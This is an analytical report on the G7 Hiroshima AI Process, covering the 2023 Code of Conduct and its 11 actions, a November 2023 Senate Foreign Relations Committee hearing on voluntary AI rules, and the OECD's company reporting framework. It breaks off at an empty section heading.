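# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee

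## How the G7 wrote its principles and code of conduct in 2023

In May 2023 the G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, their joint work on governing advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year. The European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates annually, and Japan held it in 2023. By December the governments had agreed on a short list of Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct, which sets out 11 actions for organizations that develop the most capable AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with its own AI principles from 2019, did the background research. The US State Department presented the code as a diplomatic achievement to the Senate Foreign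 Relations Committee, which oversees American diplomacy.

Both texts concern "advanced AI systems", a term the G7 never defined by computing power, test scores or any other precise threshold. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses it for "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications) and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, think the G7 probably left the term loose to keep up with the technology. The loose definition also means that a developer slightly behind the leaders cannot tell from the text whether the code applies to it.

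### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

The G7's digital ministers discussed AI governance in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, before the leaders met in Hiroshima. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) includes, as an annex, their action plan for making different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together. The leaders then took up generative AI at Hiroshima. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué of 20 May, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they instructed ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group and to hold discussions by the end of the year. They suggested that these could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use. The paragraph contains no plan for a code of conduct and does not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

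In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary pledges on safety, security and trust from seven leading AI companies. It set them out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where it also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The OECD surveyed G7 members that summer and by September had compiled their answers in its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers trends in the first half of 2023. Members' shared worries included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. They also hoped for gains in productivity, health care and climate policy.

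The ministers met again by video for one hour on 7 September 2023, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The working group had presumably settled the text beforehand, since an hour is too short to draft one. In their statement that day, the ministers committed to writing guiding principles and a code for developers, and listed ten principles that the final text "could include". The ten principles covered topics such as pre-release safety measures, public reporting, security, watermarking and technical standards. The list omitted data protection and copyright, but the ministers said they would continue to consider both.

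Seven weeks later the list had 11 entries. The new one covered training data, personal data and intellectual property. The drafters also tightened some of the wording. Developers should now "identify and mitigate" vulnerabilities after release, rather than only "endeavor" to do so as in the September version, and their risk measures should cover a system's whole life. The drafters loosened other entries, calling for watermarking only "where technically feasible" and adoption of international standards only "where appropriate". On 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened, the G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct and calling on developers to commit to applying the code. The two documents share the same 11 headings, and the code adds detailed guidance under each.

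The leaders also wanted a wider package by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed it on 1 December 2023 as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a set of cooperative projects. The projects listed in the ministers' statement of that date include work on tracing where content comes from and labelling AI output, a US-EU research arrangement, and a US-UK-Canada partnership on AI for development.

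Most of what the ministers added in December concerned those who do not build frontier models. They extended the 11 principles to all "AI actors", meaning those who design, deploy, provide or use advanced systems, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The qualifier was necessary because a firm that only uses a chatbot, for example, has no model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to protect. The ministers also added a 12th principle for these actors. It says they should share information about emerging risks and improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including on how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The ministers specified that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt. The Code of Conduct remained a text for developers and has no equivalent of the 12th principle.

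### The 11 actions

**Testing and risk reduction.** Action 1 is the longest and the most technical. A developer following it would attack its own system in search of failures, a practice called red-teaming, and would bring in independent outsiders to do the same. It would test in secure environments at several points in development, above all before release, then fix what it found and keep records of datasets, processes and decisions. The G7 listed seven kinds of risk to look for:

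- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity

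The G7 said developers should aim for systems that do not pose "unreasonable risks", but it did not define an unreasonable risk, how independent an outside tester must be, or what test result should stop a release. A company could run every test on the list, find a serious risk, decide for itself that it had mitigated the risk enough, and release the system. Under Action 5, developers should also write, apply and publish risk management policies, including privacy policies, and train staff in them.

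Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use, and act on what they find. The G7 encouraged them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider bounties or prizes for outsiders who report flaws.

Action 3 calls for developers to publish a transparency report containing "meaningful information" with every significant new release. The report should cover the developer's safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's capacities and limits, its likely effects on areas such as bias and privacy, and the results of red-teaming. It should be clear enough for users to interpret the system's output, and the developer should keep it up to date. But the developer decides which releases are "significant" and what information is "meaningful". The G7 set no format or deadline for the reports and appointed no body to check them,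 so two companies could both follow action 3 and publish reports that could not be compared.

Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another, governments and researchers. They should also join or create bodies that develop shared standards. The G7 added that such reporting should protect intellectual property.

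Under Action 6, developers should protect model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets from theft and leaks with physical and digital controls, limit access to the weights, and run a program to detect insider threats.

**Content labelling.** Under action 7, developers should attach watermarks or other provenance data to what their systems produce, including an identifier for the service or model. They should try to build tools that let users check whether a piece of content came from their system. The G7 also encouraged labels that tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

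Action 8 covers research and investment to reduce risks. Its suggested priorities include democratic values, children's safety, privacy and disinformation. Action 9 covers beneficial uses of AI, notably for climate, global health and education.

**Standards.** Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them.

**Data protection.** Action 11 is short and weakly worded, even by the standards of this text. Organizations "are encouraged" to manage the quality of their training data to limit harmful bias, and to use techniques such as privacy-preserving training, or testing and fine-tuning, to keep systems from divulging confidential information. They are also encouraged to put "appropriate safeguards" around personal data and copyrighted material. The leaders had put copyright on the agenda in May, but the G7 left open whether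 a developer needs permission to train on a copyrighted book or has to disclose that it did so. The wording is firmer only in the line that organizations should comply with applicable law, which they were already required to do.

### How American the text is

The White House commitments had eight points. The table sets them beside the 11 actions.

| Code of Conduct, October 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | What the G7 kept, added or dropped |
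|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing and risk reduction | 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Kept weapons, cyber, tool use, self-replication and bias. Added nuclear risks, democratic values, chain reactions and record-keeping |
| 2. Monitoring after release | 4. Bounties or prizes for finding flaws | Added monitoring of incidents and misuse. Reduced bounties from a commitment to a suggestion |
| 3. Public reporting | 6. Public reports on capabilities and limits | Kept the main contents. Added human rights and updating. Dropped an explicit allowance for withholding findings that would be irresponsible to publish |
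| 4. Information sharing | 2. Sharing among companies and governments | Added incident reporting and protection of intellectual property. Dropped the reference to a US government risk framework |
| 5. Governance and risk policies | No separate commitment | Added |
| 6. Security | 3. Protection of unreleased model weights | Kept weights and insider threats. Added physical security, algorithms, servers and datasets |
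| 7. Content labelling | 5. Marking of AI-generated audio and images | Widened to AI-generated content in general. Added notices that a user is dealing with AI, and the "technically feasible" qualifier |
| 8. Research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks | Kept bias, privacy and children. Added democratic values, disinformation and environmental effects |
| 9. Global challenges | 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | Kept climate, health and public education. Added the UN development goals. Dropped cyber defence |
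| 10. Technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Made into a separate action |
| 11. Data, privacy and intellectual property | No separate commitment; privacy appears under 7 | Added |

All eight American commitments reappear in some form in the code, in places with nearly unchanged wording. Both texts include the caveat that hacking abilities can serve defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Both describe the insider-threat program in nearly the same phrase, and both specify that provenance data should identify the model but need not identify the user. In several places the code also has organizations "commit" to things, although no organization signed it. The verb is quite possibly left over from the company pledges.

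The G7 departed furthest from the American original in scope. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful than any then released, and they name GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as the benchmark. The G7 dropped that benchmark, addressed universities and public bodies as well as companies, and added language on human rights and the rule of law.

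In written answers printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), the State Department described the 11 principles as "directly inspired by" the US commitments. That description is fair for the core provisions on safety and security but overstated for action 11, whose subject appeared in the Hiroshima communiqué two months before the companies made their pledges. The US administration also consulted 20 governments while developing the pledges, including those of the other six G7 countries, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The code's safety provisions are best described as an American draft, placed within a legal and political framing that the G7 supplied together.

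It is harder to establish who negotiated for the United States. The White House's part is the best documented. It secured the company pledges and consulted foreign governments on them, and the federal collection of presidential documents includes the October text among President Biden's joint statements (G7, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The State Department handled the diplomacy. Nathaniel Fick, then ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, oversaw the two offices that lead its technology work. His *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2023) reported constant engagement with allies in the G7 and the OECD. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened the eight further companies that joined the pledges in September. Neither ministerial statement identifies the delegates or the American agency that sat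 in the working group. The Commerce Department may well have helped to draft the code, but these documents do not show it.

### A code without signatures

The Code of Conduct is a non-binding instrument, a text agreed between governments that creates no obligation under international law and needs no Senate vote. It has no signature page. The leaders "welcomed" it, and organizations "may endorse" it. Some immediately did so in public statements. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised it for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States. The code sets no deadlines for companies that endorse it and no penalties if they fail to act.

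The code also lets governments implement the actions in their own ways. In September, the ministers had said these could include legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two. This flexibility let the European Union and the United States welcome the same text without changing their policies. The EU was negotiating its binding AI Act, while the US was relying on company pledges as Congress discussed legislation. As a result, a developer can satisfy the code by complying with existing law in one G7 country and by making a voluntary commitment in another.

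A text of this kind can still have effects. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of the analysis by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes several: companies may write the code into private contracts, courts may consider it when deciding liability, and legislators may borrow from it. Each effect depends on someone outside the G7 process choosing to use the code and being able to tell whether a company has followed it. The G7 had recognized at least the difficulty of checking compliance. In the code itself, the governments promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, which led to the reporting framework of 2025. In December 2023, the ministers planned a website listing the organizations that had committed to the code.

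## The Senate Foreign Relations Committee questions the voluntary approach, November 2023

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had no vote on the Code of Conduct because the code is non-binding and contains no legal obligation for the Senate to consent to. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the committee examines it before the full Senate does. Presidents can also make binding executive agreements without that vote if a statute, an earlier treaty or the Constitution authorizes them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties.

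The committee could help decide how many diplomats were available to promote the code, though it could not amend the text. Its website lists its work as nominations, treaties, legislation and hearings. It reviews nominees for ambassadorships and senior State Department posts, and it writes bills that authorize the department's offices and programs. At a hearing on AI on 15 November 2023, its senior Republican, James Risch, reminded Nathaniel Fick that Congress had established Fick's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy partly to work with allies on technology. The chairman, Benjamin Cardin, later asked in writing whether the department needed more resources or powers for AI. The department requested more staff and suggested a dedicated foreign assistance fund for cyber and digital technology.

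### The duty to report non-binding texts

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress any binding agreement that did not go to the Senate as a treaty, but it did not cover non-binding texts. In a report on this gap, printed in the Congressional Record's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022), the committee complained that administrations increasingly relied on such texts and had sometimes refused to hand over even the final wording. Risch and Robert Menendez, then the chairman, had proposed extending the act in 2021, and Congress did so in December 2022. The change took effect on 19 September 2023, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The G7 published the Code of Conduct less than six weeks later.

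The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out the amended act's two-part test. First, the United States negotiates, signs, brings into operation or implements the text with a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign body. Second, either the text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee has written to the Secretary of State about it. The Secretary must then send Congress the text and its legal basis in the next monthly report, and in most cases publish both within 120 days of the text becoming operative. Texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

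The code clearly meets the first part of the test, since the United States negotiated it with six other governments and the EU. Its significance is more open to argument. The State Department's regulation lists several factors to weigh:

- the text's importance to relations with another country
- its effect on the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States
- any need to change US law
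- any new commitment or risk for the whole nation
- the interest of Congress or the public

The code requires no change to US law and puts no legal duty on anyone, which counts against reporting it. But Congress and the public were plainly interested in AI, which favors reporting it, and one factor may be enough. In December 2023 the department deleted a phrase from the regulation so that nobody would think a text had to meet several factors, as the Federal Register's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) explains. The committee had also urged the executive branch to "err on the side of inclusion" in close cases, and had said that neither the form of a text nor the number of participants should decide the matter. The department told Cardin that the code was "a significant diplomatic achievement". Such an achievement would almost certainly have a significant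 impact on foreign policy, so the better reading is that the code qualified.

The published evidence does not show whether the department reported any Hiroshima text, including the December framework, to Congress under the act. The department did report another set of AI principles, a multilateral political understanding on military uses, which the Congressional Research Service includes among its examples. So the department does not treat AI principles agreed among many governments as outside the act.

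If the code were missing from the monthly lists, that would not prove that officials had decided against reporting it. GAO found that the department could not be reasonably sure of catching every reportable text. Each month the department's treaty office asks other offices and agencies to reply if they have a non-binding instrument to report, but it does not ask them to confirm when they have none. The department also reported a quarter of its non-binding instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. Non-binding instruments made up 88 of the 311 texts it reported in that period, according to Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*.

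Reporting the code to Congress would have made little practical difference. The act gives Congress notice of a text but no power to approve or reject it, and the G7 had already published the code. A report would have added a statement of legal authority, but for non-binding texts the department uses a standard paragraph about the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy.

Cardin or Risch could also have removed any doubt by writing to the Secretary. The committee's ranking member did so in April 2025 to get the text of arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its May report.

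### Cardin and Risch on rivals who would not comply

The hearing took place 16 days after the G7 published the code and lasted 81 minutes. Matthew Graviss, the State Department's chief data and AI officer, testified about the department's use of AI, such as a machine-learning system that helps declassify diplomatic cables. Fick covered international rules. In his opening statement, he gave the code one sentence, describing it as the product of strong US leadership and saying it drew heavily on the White House commitments. According to the committee's transcript, the argument that followed was about those commitments and about voluntary rules in general.

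Cardin was the first to question the voluntary approach. He said voluntary standards worked "up to a point", but China would not be as "nice" about following them as the United States. He asked whether the administration meant to lead only by example or wanted more enforceable international guardrails. Fick replied that the administration had started with voluntary commitments for two reasons: "Voluntary equals innovation. Voluntary also equals speed." He said they did not hold American companies back in a race with geopolitical rivals, and the government could obtain them quickly. He called them a first step, useful for building international agreement on safety, security and trust, and said the administration did not intend them to be the last.

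A pledge that barely slows a company down may also change little about what the company does, a tension in this defense that nobody at the hearing pursued. Fick could have answered that some precautions take little time, or that companies would want them anyway, but he did not say which of the commitments he expected to change behavior.

Cardin thought the answer was fine for allies, but he wanted to know what incentives or penalties the department was negotiating for governments such as China, Russia and North Korea. Fick said the United States could out-innovate its rivals and use export controls to keep the most advanced semiconductors from them. He said it could also build a broad coalition around norms of responsible behavior, which would give it "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to call out countries that broke them.

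Only the export controls directly constrained a rival, and they did not come from the code or the company pledges. Cardin was not satisfied and noted that Congress had often encouraged or required administrations to sanction bad actors. He said that without more direction from the department, Congress might have to do so again on its own.

Risch asked more bluntly whether anybody in the room thought that China or Russia would voluntarily comply with international norms when doing so was against their interests. He said that Russia would not obey the UN's simplest rule about leaving its neighbors alone, and that China ignored the rules on technology and patents. He compared the discussion to the hopeful early days of the internet, when people did not expect governments to use it to interfere in other countries' elections.

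Fick then clarified that the commitments were voluntary promises by the leading AI companies, not by states. This is correct, and it applies to the code as well. A company in California can test its models for dangerous capabilities whatever the Chinese government does, and that testing would still be useful if China refused to cooperate.

But the clarification does not answer the senators' question of what would restrain a hostile government, because a promise by an American company cannot do that. Fick then said the administration wanted businesses around the world to support the commitments, and then to have them become the basis of "codes and frameworks for governments". Risch's doubt applies in full to any such codes, since governments would be the ones expected to follow them.

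Fick conceded much of this. He said twice that the administration was not naive about its adversaries, and he called controlling access to software "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". If North Korea could build nuclear weapons while poor, isolated and under sanctions, he said, it could more easily develop sophisticated software. This is consistent with his case for export controls, because governments can track advanced chips, which are physical goods, more easily than code. But it means that the controls can slow a rival without preventing it from getting AI.

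The senators also asked how compliance could be verified. Risch asked how anyone would get countries to behave "in a laboratory with the door closed and locked". Fick's plan to call out violators depends on detecting violations, and neither the White House commitments nor the code provides for inspecting a foreign laboratory. Menendez raised the same problem about a possible agreement with China to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Fick called his question about inspection and enforcement "exactly the right one" and referred it to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

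It is also easier to hold a government to norms it has accepted. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the UK's AI Safety Summit two weeks earlier, and Cardin asked in writing whether it was appropriate for China to attend. The department replied that Britain had decided to invite China, and that China's endorsement of language on human rights and transparency helped align international norms with American interests. Other governments have weaker grounds for complaining about China's conduct under the G7 code, since China neither negotiated nor endorsed it.

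Fick gave a better answer to the worry about rivals later, when Senator John Barrasso asked about Chinese theft of American AI technology. He pointed to the security commitments, under which companies protect their most advanced models. Good safeguards make model weights harder to steal regardless of which norms a rival accepts, but they do nothing about models that the rival builds itself.

### Allies and the choice of forum

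Senator Pete Ricketts was more worried about the EU. He asked whether its AI Act, then in final negotiations, would hold back American companies, which often adopt European standards worldwide. Fick said that the draft predated ChatGPT and would hinder law enforcement cooperation, and that companies had told him it protected intellectual property poorly. In the previous three weeks, he had argued against overregulation to a German minister and to President Emmanuel Macron of France. The United States and the EU had just welcomed the Code of Conduct, but they still disagreed over binding rules.

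He told Barrasso that there was a role for "appropriate regulation" of such powerful technology, as long as the innovation economy stayed healthy. He told Menendez, who feared that China would write the world's AI rules, that American foreign policy would rarely be stronger than domestic policy in the same area, and that the country had to put its own AI policy in order.

Senator Todd Young, who had helped organize the Senate's private briefings on AI, mentioned the G7, the EU and the British summit and asked where these efforts should come together. He wanted to know whether the department would work through existing institutions, call special conventions or negotiate country by country. Fick listed the G7 code, President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley meeting and the EU's AI Act. He said the next step was to make them converge in a comprehensive policy framework that would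 benefit rights-respecting allies and include as many "middle ground" states as possible.

Young pressed Fick on whether the department had chosen a format or decided who would take part. Fick described two options. One was a new alliance of "techno democracies", a T-12 or T-15, which think tanks had been discussing. The other was to use existing groups and make sure they were fit for the purpose. He and Secretary of State Antony Blinken preferred existing groups because a new one would need its own secretariat and more meetings.

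That preference suited the Hiroshima AI Process, which used the G7's annual meetings and relied on the OECD for research. But it only partly answered Young's question, because Fick wanted AI governance "threaded through" all the existing organizations without putting any one in charge. To follow the work, the committee would have to track many meetings at once. Young asked Fick to keep members informed about who would convene, when, and with what agenda, and hoped this would happen in the first half of 2024.

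### Cardin's written questions on Hiroshima

Nobody said the word "Hiroshima" at the hearing, and it does not appear in the witnesses' prepared statements. All five uses in the printed record are in the written questions for the record that Cardin sent after the hearing and in the department's answers. Four are in a pair of questions about the process itself, and the fifth is in the answer about China and Bletchley.

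Cardin first asked how the process fitted the administration's broader goal of leading with partners on AI governance. The department answered that the code had helped to "internationalize" domestic efforts such as the White House commitments and advanced the American approach through a larger multilateral framework. It called the code the most substantive international effort on AI governance so far and proof that democracies could move quickly. It added that several leading US companies had voiced support and that companies in other G7 countries were "moving toward support".

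The department also pointed out that the G7 leaders had released the code before the British summit and before the EU adopted its AI Act, while interest at the UN was growing. It evidently saw value in getting the G7 to agree on an American-inspired text before other bodies wrote theirs. This was a reasonable diplomatic aim, and the department had largely achieved it. Its answer contained no evidence that any company had changed its practices because of the code, though such evidence would have been hard to find so soon.

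In his second question, he asked whether, given that the code was voluntary, the administration expected the process to lead to "more enforceable actions in the future". The department did not answer yes or no, but said that starting with voluntary principles kept governments aligned with industry and researchers and prevented regulation from stifling innovation. It said domestic regulations, which "may include enforceable actions" based on risk, could then inform international discussions. It added that the president supported bipartisan legislation along these lines.

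Cardin had asked whether an international process would produce enforceable rules. The department replied that any enforceable rules would come from domestic law, which would then inform international talks. In the United States, that would leave the matter to Congress, including Cardin himself. The reply most likely means that the department did not expect the G7 to produce binding rules, though it avoided saying so.

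The department gave a similar reply to Senator Brian Schatz, who asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would strengthen American diplomacy. It described the voluntary commitments and the technical difficulty of labelling, but took no position on a legal duty. It was much more direct about privacy, telling Cardin that the lack of a general federal privacy law made it harder for American diplomats to seek commitments from other governments on data.

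The missing word alone proves little, since Fick twice mentioned the code aloud and attributed it to the G7. The senators' questions are better evidence of how little attention the process received. Nine senators spoke, and none asked about the 11 actions, which companies would adopt them or how the G7 would check that they had. Risch and Menendez, who had proposed the reporting law for non-binding texts, both attended, but neither asked whether the department would report the code, although the deadline was two weeks away.

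## How companies report on the code to the OECD, 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2023, a company could endorse the Code of Conduct, but outsiders had no regular way to learn what it did afterward. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made wider use of the code one of its priorities. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the ministers renewed the commitment to monitoring tools made in the code. Their working group then asked the OECD for help, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The G7 wanted to monitor only organizations that chose to apply the code, so other companies would not have to answer any questions.

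The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from a task force of 17 organizations, which the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists by name. Most were companies that might later fill it in, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These companies knew what a developer could realistically disclose, but they also got a say in what they would be asked.

Between July and 6 September 2024, 20 organizations from ten countries tested the draft. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms specializing in AI compliance and auditing. None came from Italy or France. Participants liked the choice of topics but found some questions repetitive and some terms and instructions unclear, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. They also wanted the exercise to fit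 with other voluntary reporting they already did, and worried about what would happen to confidential information.

The G7 settled the final version of the reporting framework in December 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025. That day, the OECD (2025) announced that 13 companies had already pledged to take part, and it invited first reports by 15 April. Twelve had reports online by 23 April, and the last, Amazon, followed on 31 October.

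### The 39 questions

The first version had 39 questions in seven areas. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists which of the code's actions each area covers.

| Area | Questions | Actions covered | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Testing whether a system is fit to leave development |
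| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Public reporting of incidents |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 | Labels and watermarks |
| 6. Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Work to limit economic and environmental risks |
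| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Support for digital literacy |

The questions were open-ended, with no page limit, except for one yes-or-no question about the use of incident reports. Organizations filled in the form online and ticked a box confirming that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then published the answers and encouraged yearly updates.

On its page of submitted reports, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. Organizations that report can use a Hiroshima brand, but the OECD says this does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. A published report therefore shows what a company was willing to state publicly about itself, which is useful but well short of an audit.

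### OpenAI's answer on red-teaming

Under action 1 of the code, developers should have independent outsiders test their systems. The matching question, 1c, is about how an organization tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI replied that it used human and automated red-teaming, including a network of outside experts.

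OpenAI reported that before launching GPT-4o, for example, it had worked with more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. It also named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, as testing partners. For details, it linked to its system cards, the public documents that describe a model's tests and limits.

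An outsider could check part of this by comparing the figures with those in the GPT-4o system card, or by reading what OpenAI published about Apollo's and METR's tests of its o1 model and asking the two organizations whether the account is fair. But an outsider could not learn which of the 100 testers' findings OpenAI left out, or whether any finding delayed a release.

OpenAI also did not say in this answer what test result would have made GPT-4o unfit for release, although the question was about fitness. It came closer in answer 1a, where it explained that a model with "High" capability in a risk category needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The G7 similarly did not define an unreasonable risk in the code.

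Other answers contain fewer details that can be checked. OpenAI wrote that it shared information on incidents "when appropriate", through customer contacts, legally required disclosures and public posts. In that answer it named no incident, gave no count, and stated no rule for deciding what was appropriate. It answered a question about joint projects on AI safety and risk evaluation tools by referring readers to its answer on watermarks and content labels, which is mostly about a different subject.

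These answers describe the company's position in April 2025. OpenAI has since filed a second report, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026.

### The first 25 reports

Accounts of the first round give 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports, depending on when the writers counted. The publication dates on the OECD's list show that 19 reports were online by 23 April 2025. The 20th, from TELUS Digital of Canada, appeared on 28 May. There were 24 by 18 November, and Infosys of India filed the 25th and last on 29 December.

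The full first round had 25 reports, but the OECD's analysis covers only the first 20. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page suggests that the analysis covered all 25, which cannot be right because the last five came out after it.

Nine of the 25 organizations were Japanese and seven were American. France, Italy and the United Kingdom had none. The group included Google, Microsoft, a preparatory school in South Korea and a few firms with fewer than ten employees.

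In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, September 2025), Perset and Fialho Esposito compared the first 20 reports area by area, described common practices, and called their insights preliminary. The answers were unverified and came from volunteers, who are probably more careful than the average developer, so the analysis cannot show how common any practice is across the industry.

Practices differed by type of organization, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the findings. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that serve consumers published model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the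 public cannot see.

Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but few had done more under action 7 of the code. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures, but adoption remained limited. Many organizations worked with governments and academics, while fewer had ties with civil society groups.

*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) also notes that companies put heavy emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Senator Ricketts had worried about this influence at the 2023 hearing. A company with customers in Europe has to deal with European law whatever the code allows.

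### General answers that are hard to compare

Researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology published the most thorough criticism, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They examined 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework or worked for AI companies and civil society groups. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is weaker evidence than their reading of the reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers now works for Amazon, but the findings are not favorable to large developers.

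They concluded that most answers "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programs and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers often could not tell whether a company's policies worked. Most companies also did not distinguish their existing practices from those they were planning or testing.

The reports were hard to compare because the organizations had not answered on the same basis. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists Anthropic's at ten pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Page counts are a poor measure of candor, but a customer comparing the three companies' testing would have very different material to work with.

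About a third of the organizations linked heavily to outside pages, some to add detail and others in place of an answer. A company can later change or delete a linked page, which makes it hard to see how its practices have developed.

Bogen and colleagues also found that developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and pointed to documents they had written for other purposes. Many smaller developers wrote at length about testing but said little about governance, and some included promotional material. The questions were partly to blame, because many began with some version of "Does your organization", which invited a yes and a general description.

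Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Unmitigated?*, calling the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their study was broader, searching public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks.

Developers of general-purpose AI in the sample acknowledged discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample includes only publicly traded developers, and the study did not grade the Hiroshima reports. But the study's findings suggest that companies tend to avoid some of the most serious topics when they can choose what to report, and an open questionnaire leaves much of that choice to them.

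Participants saw more value in reporting, much of it inside their own organizations. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is believable, since a company that has to explain its procedures in writing may well notice a missing one. Reports also let participants compare themselves with their peers. In a handbook from the University of Tokyo (2026), Muneki Nemoto of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT describes AI risk management as an area where companies should cooperate instead of competing. The evidence for these benefits comes from the participants themselves, however, and does not show that any of them made a system safer as a result.

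Business at OECD (2025), which represents business groups, called the framework a "promising potential tool" for making expectations more consistent across countries. It said a common format could make companies' measures easier to compare. It issued the statement on 14 April 2025, before most of the large developers' reports were out. The reports largely did not make the measures easier to compare.

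Participating companies asked the OECD for clearer guidance and more structured answers, but strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. The objection is reasonable, because in a voluntary system a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But a company with good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company with poor ones. Independent checks would ease the problem by making it riskier to hide weaknesses, though they would also make reporting more expensive, especially for small firms.

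### What version 2.0 changed

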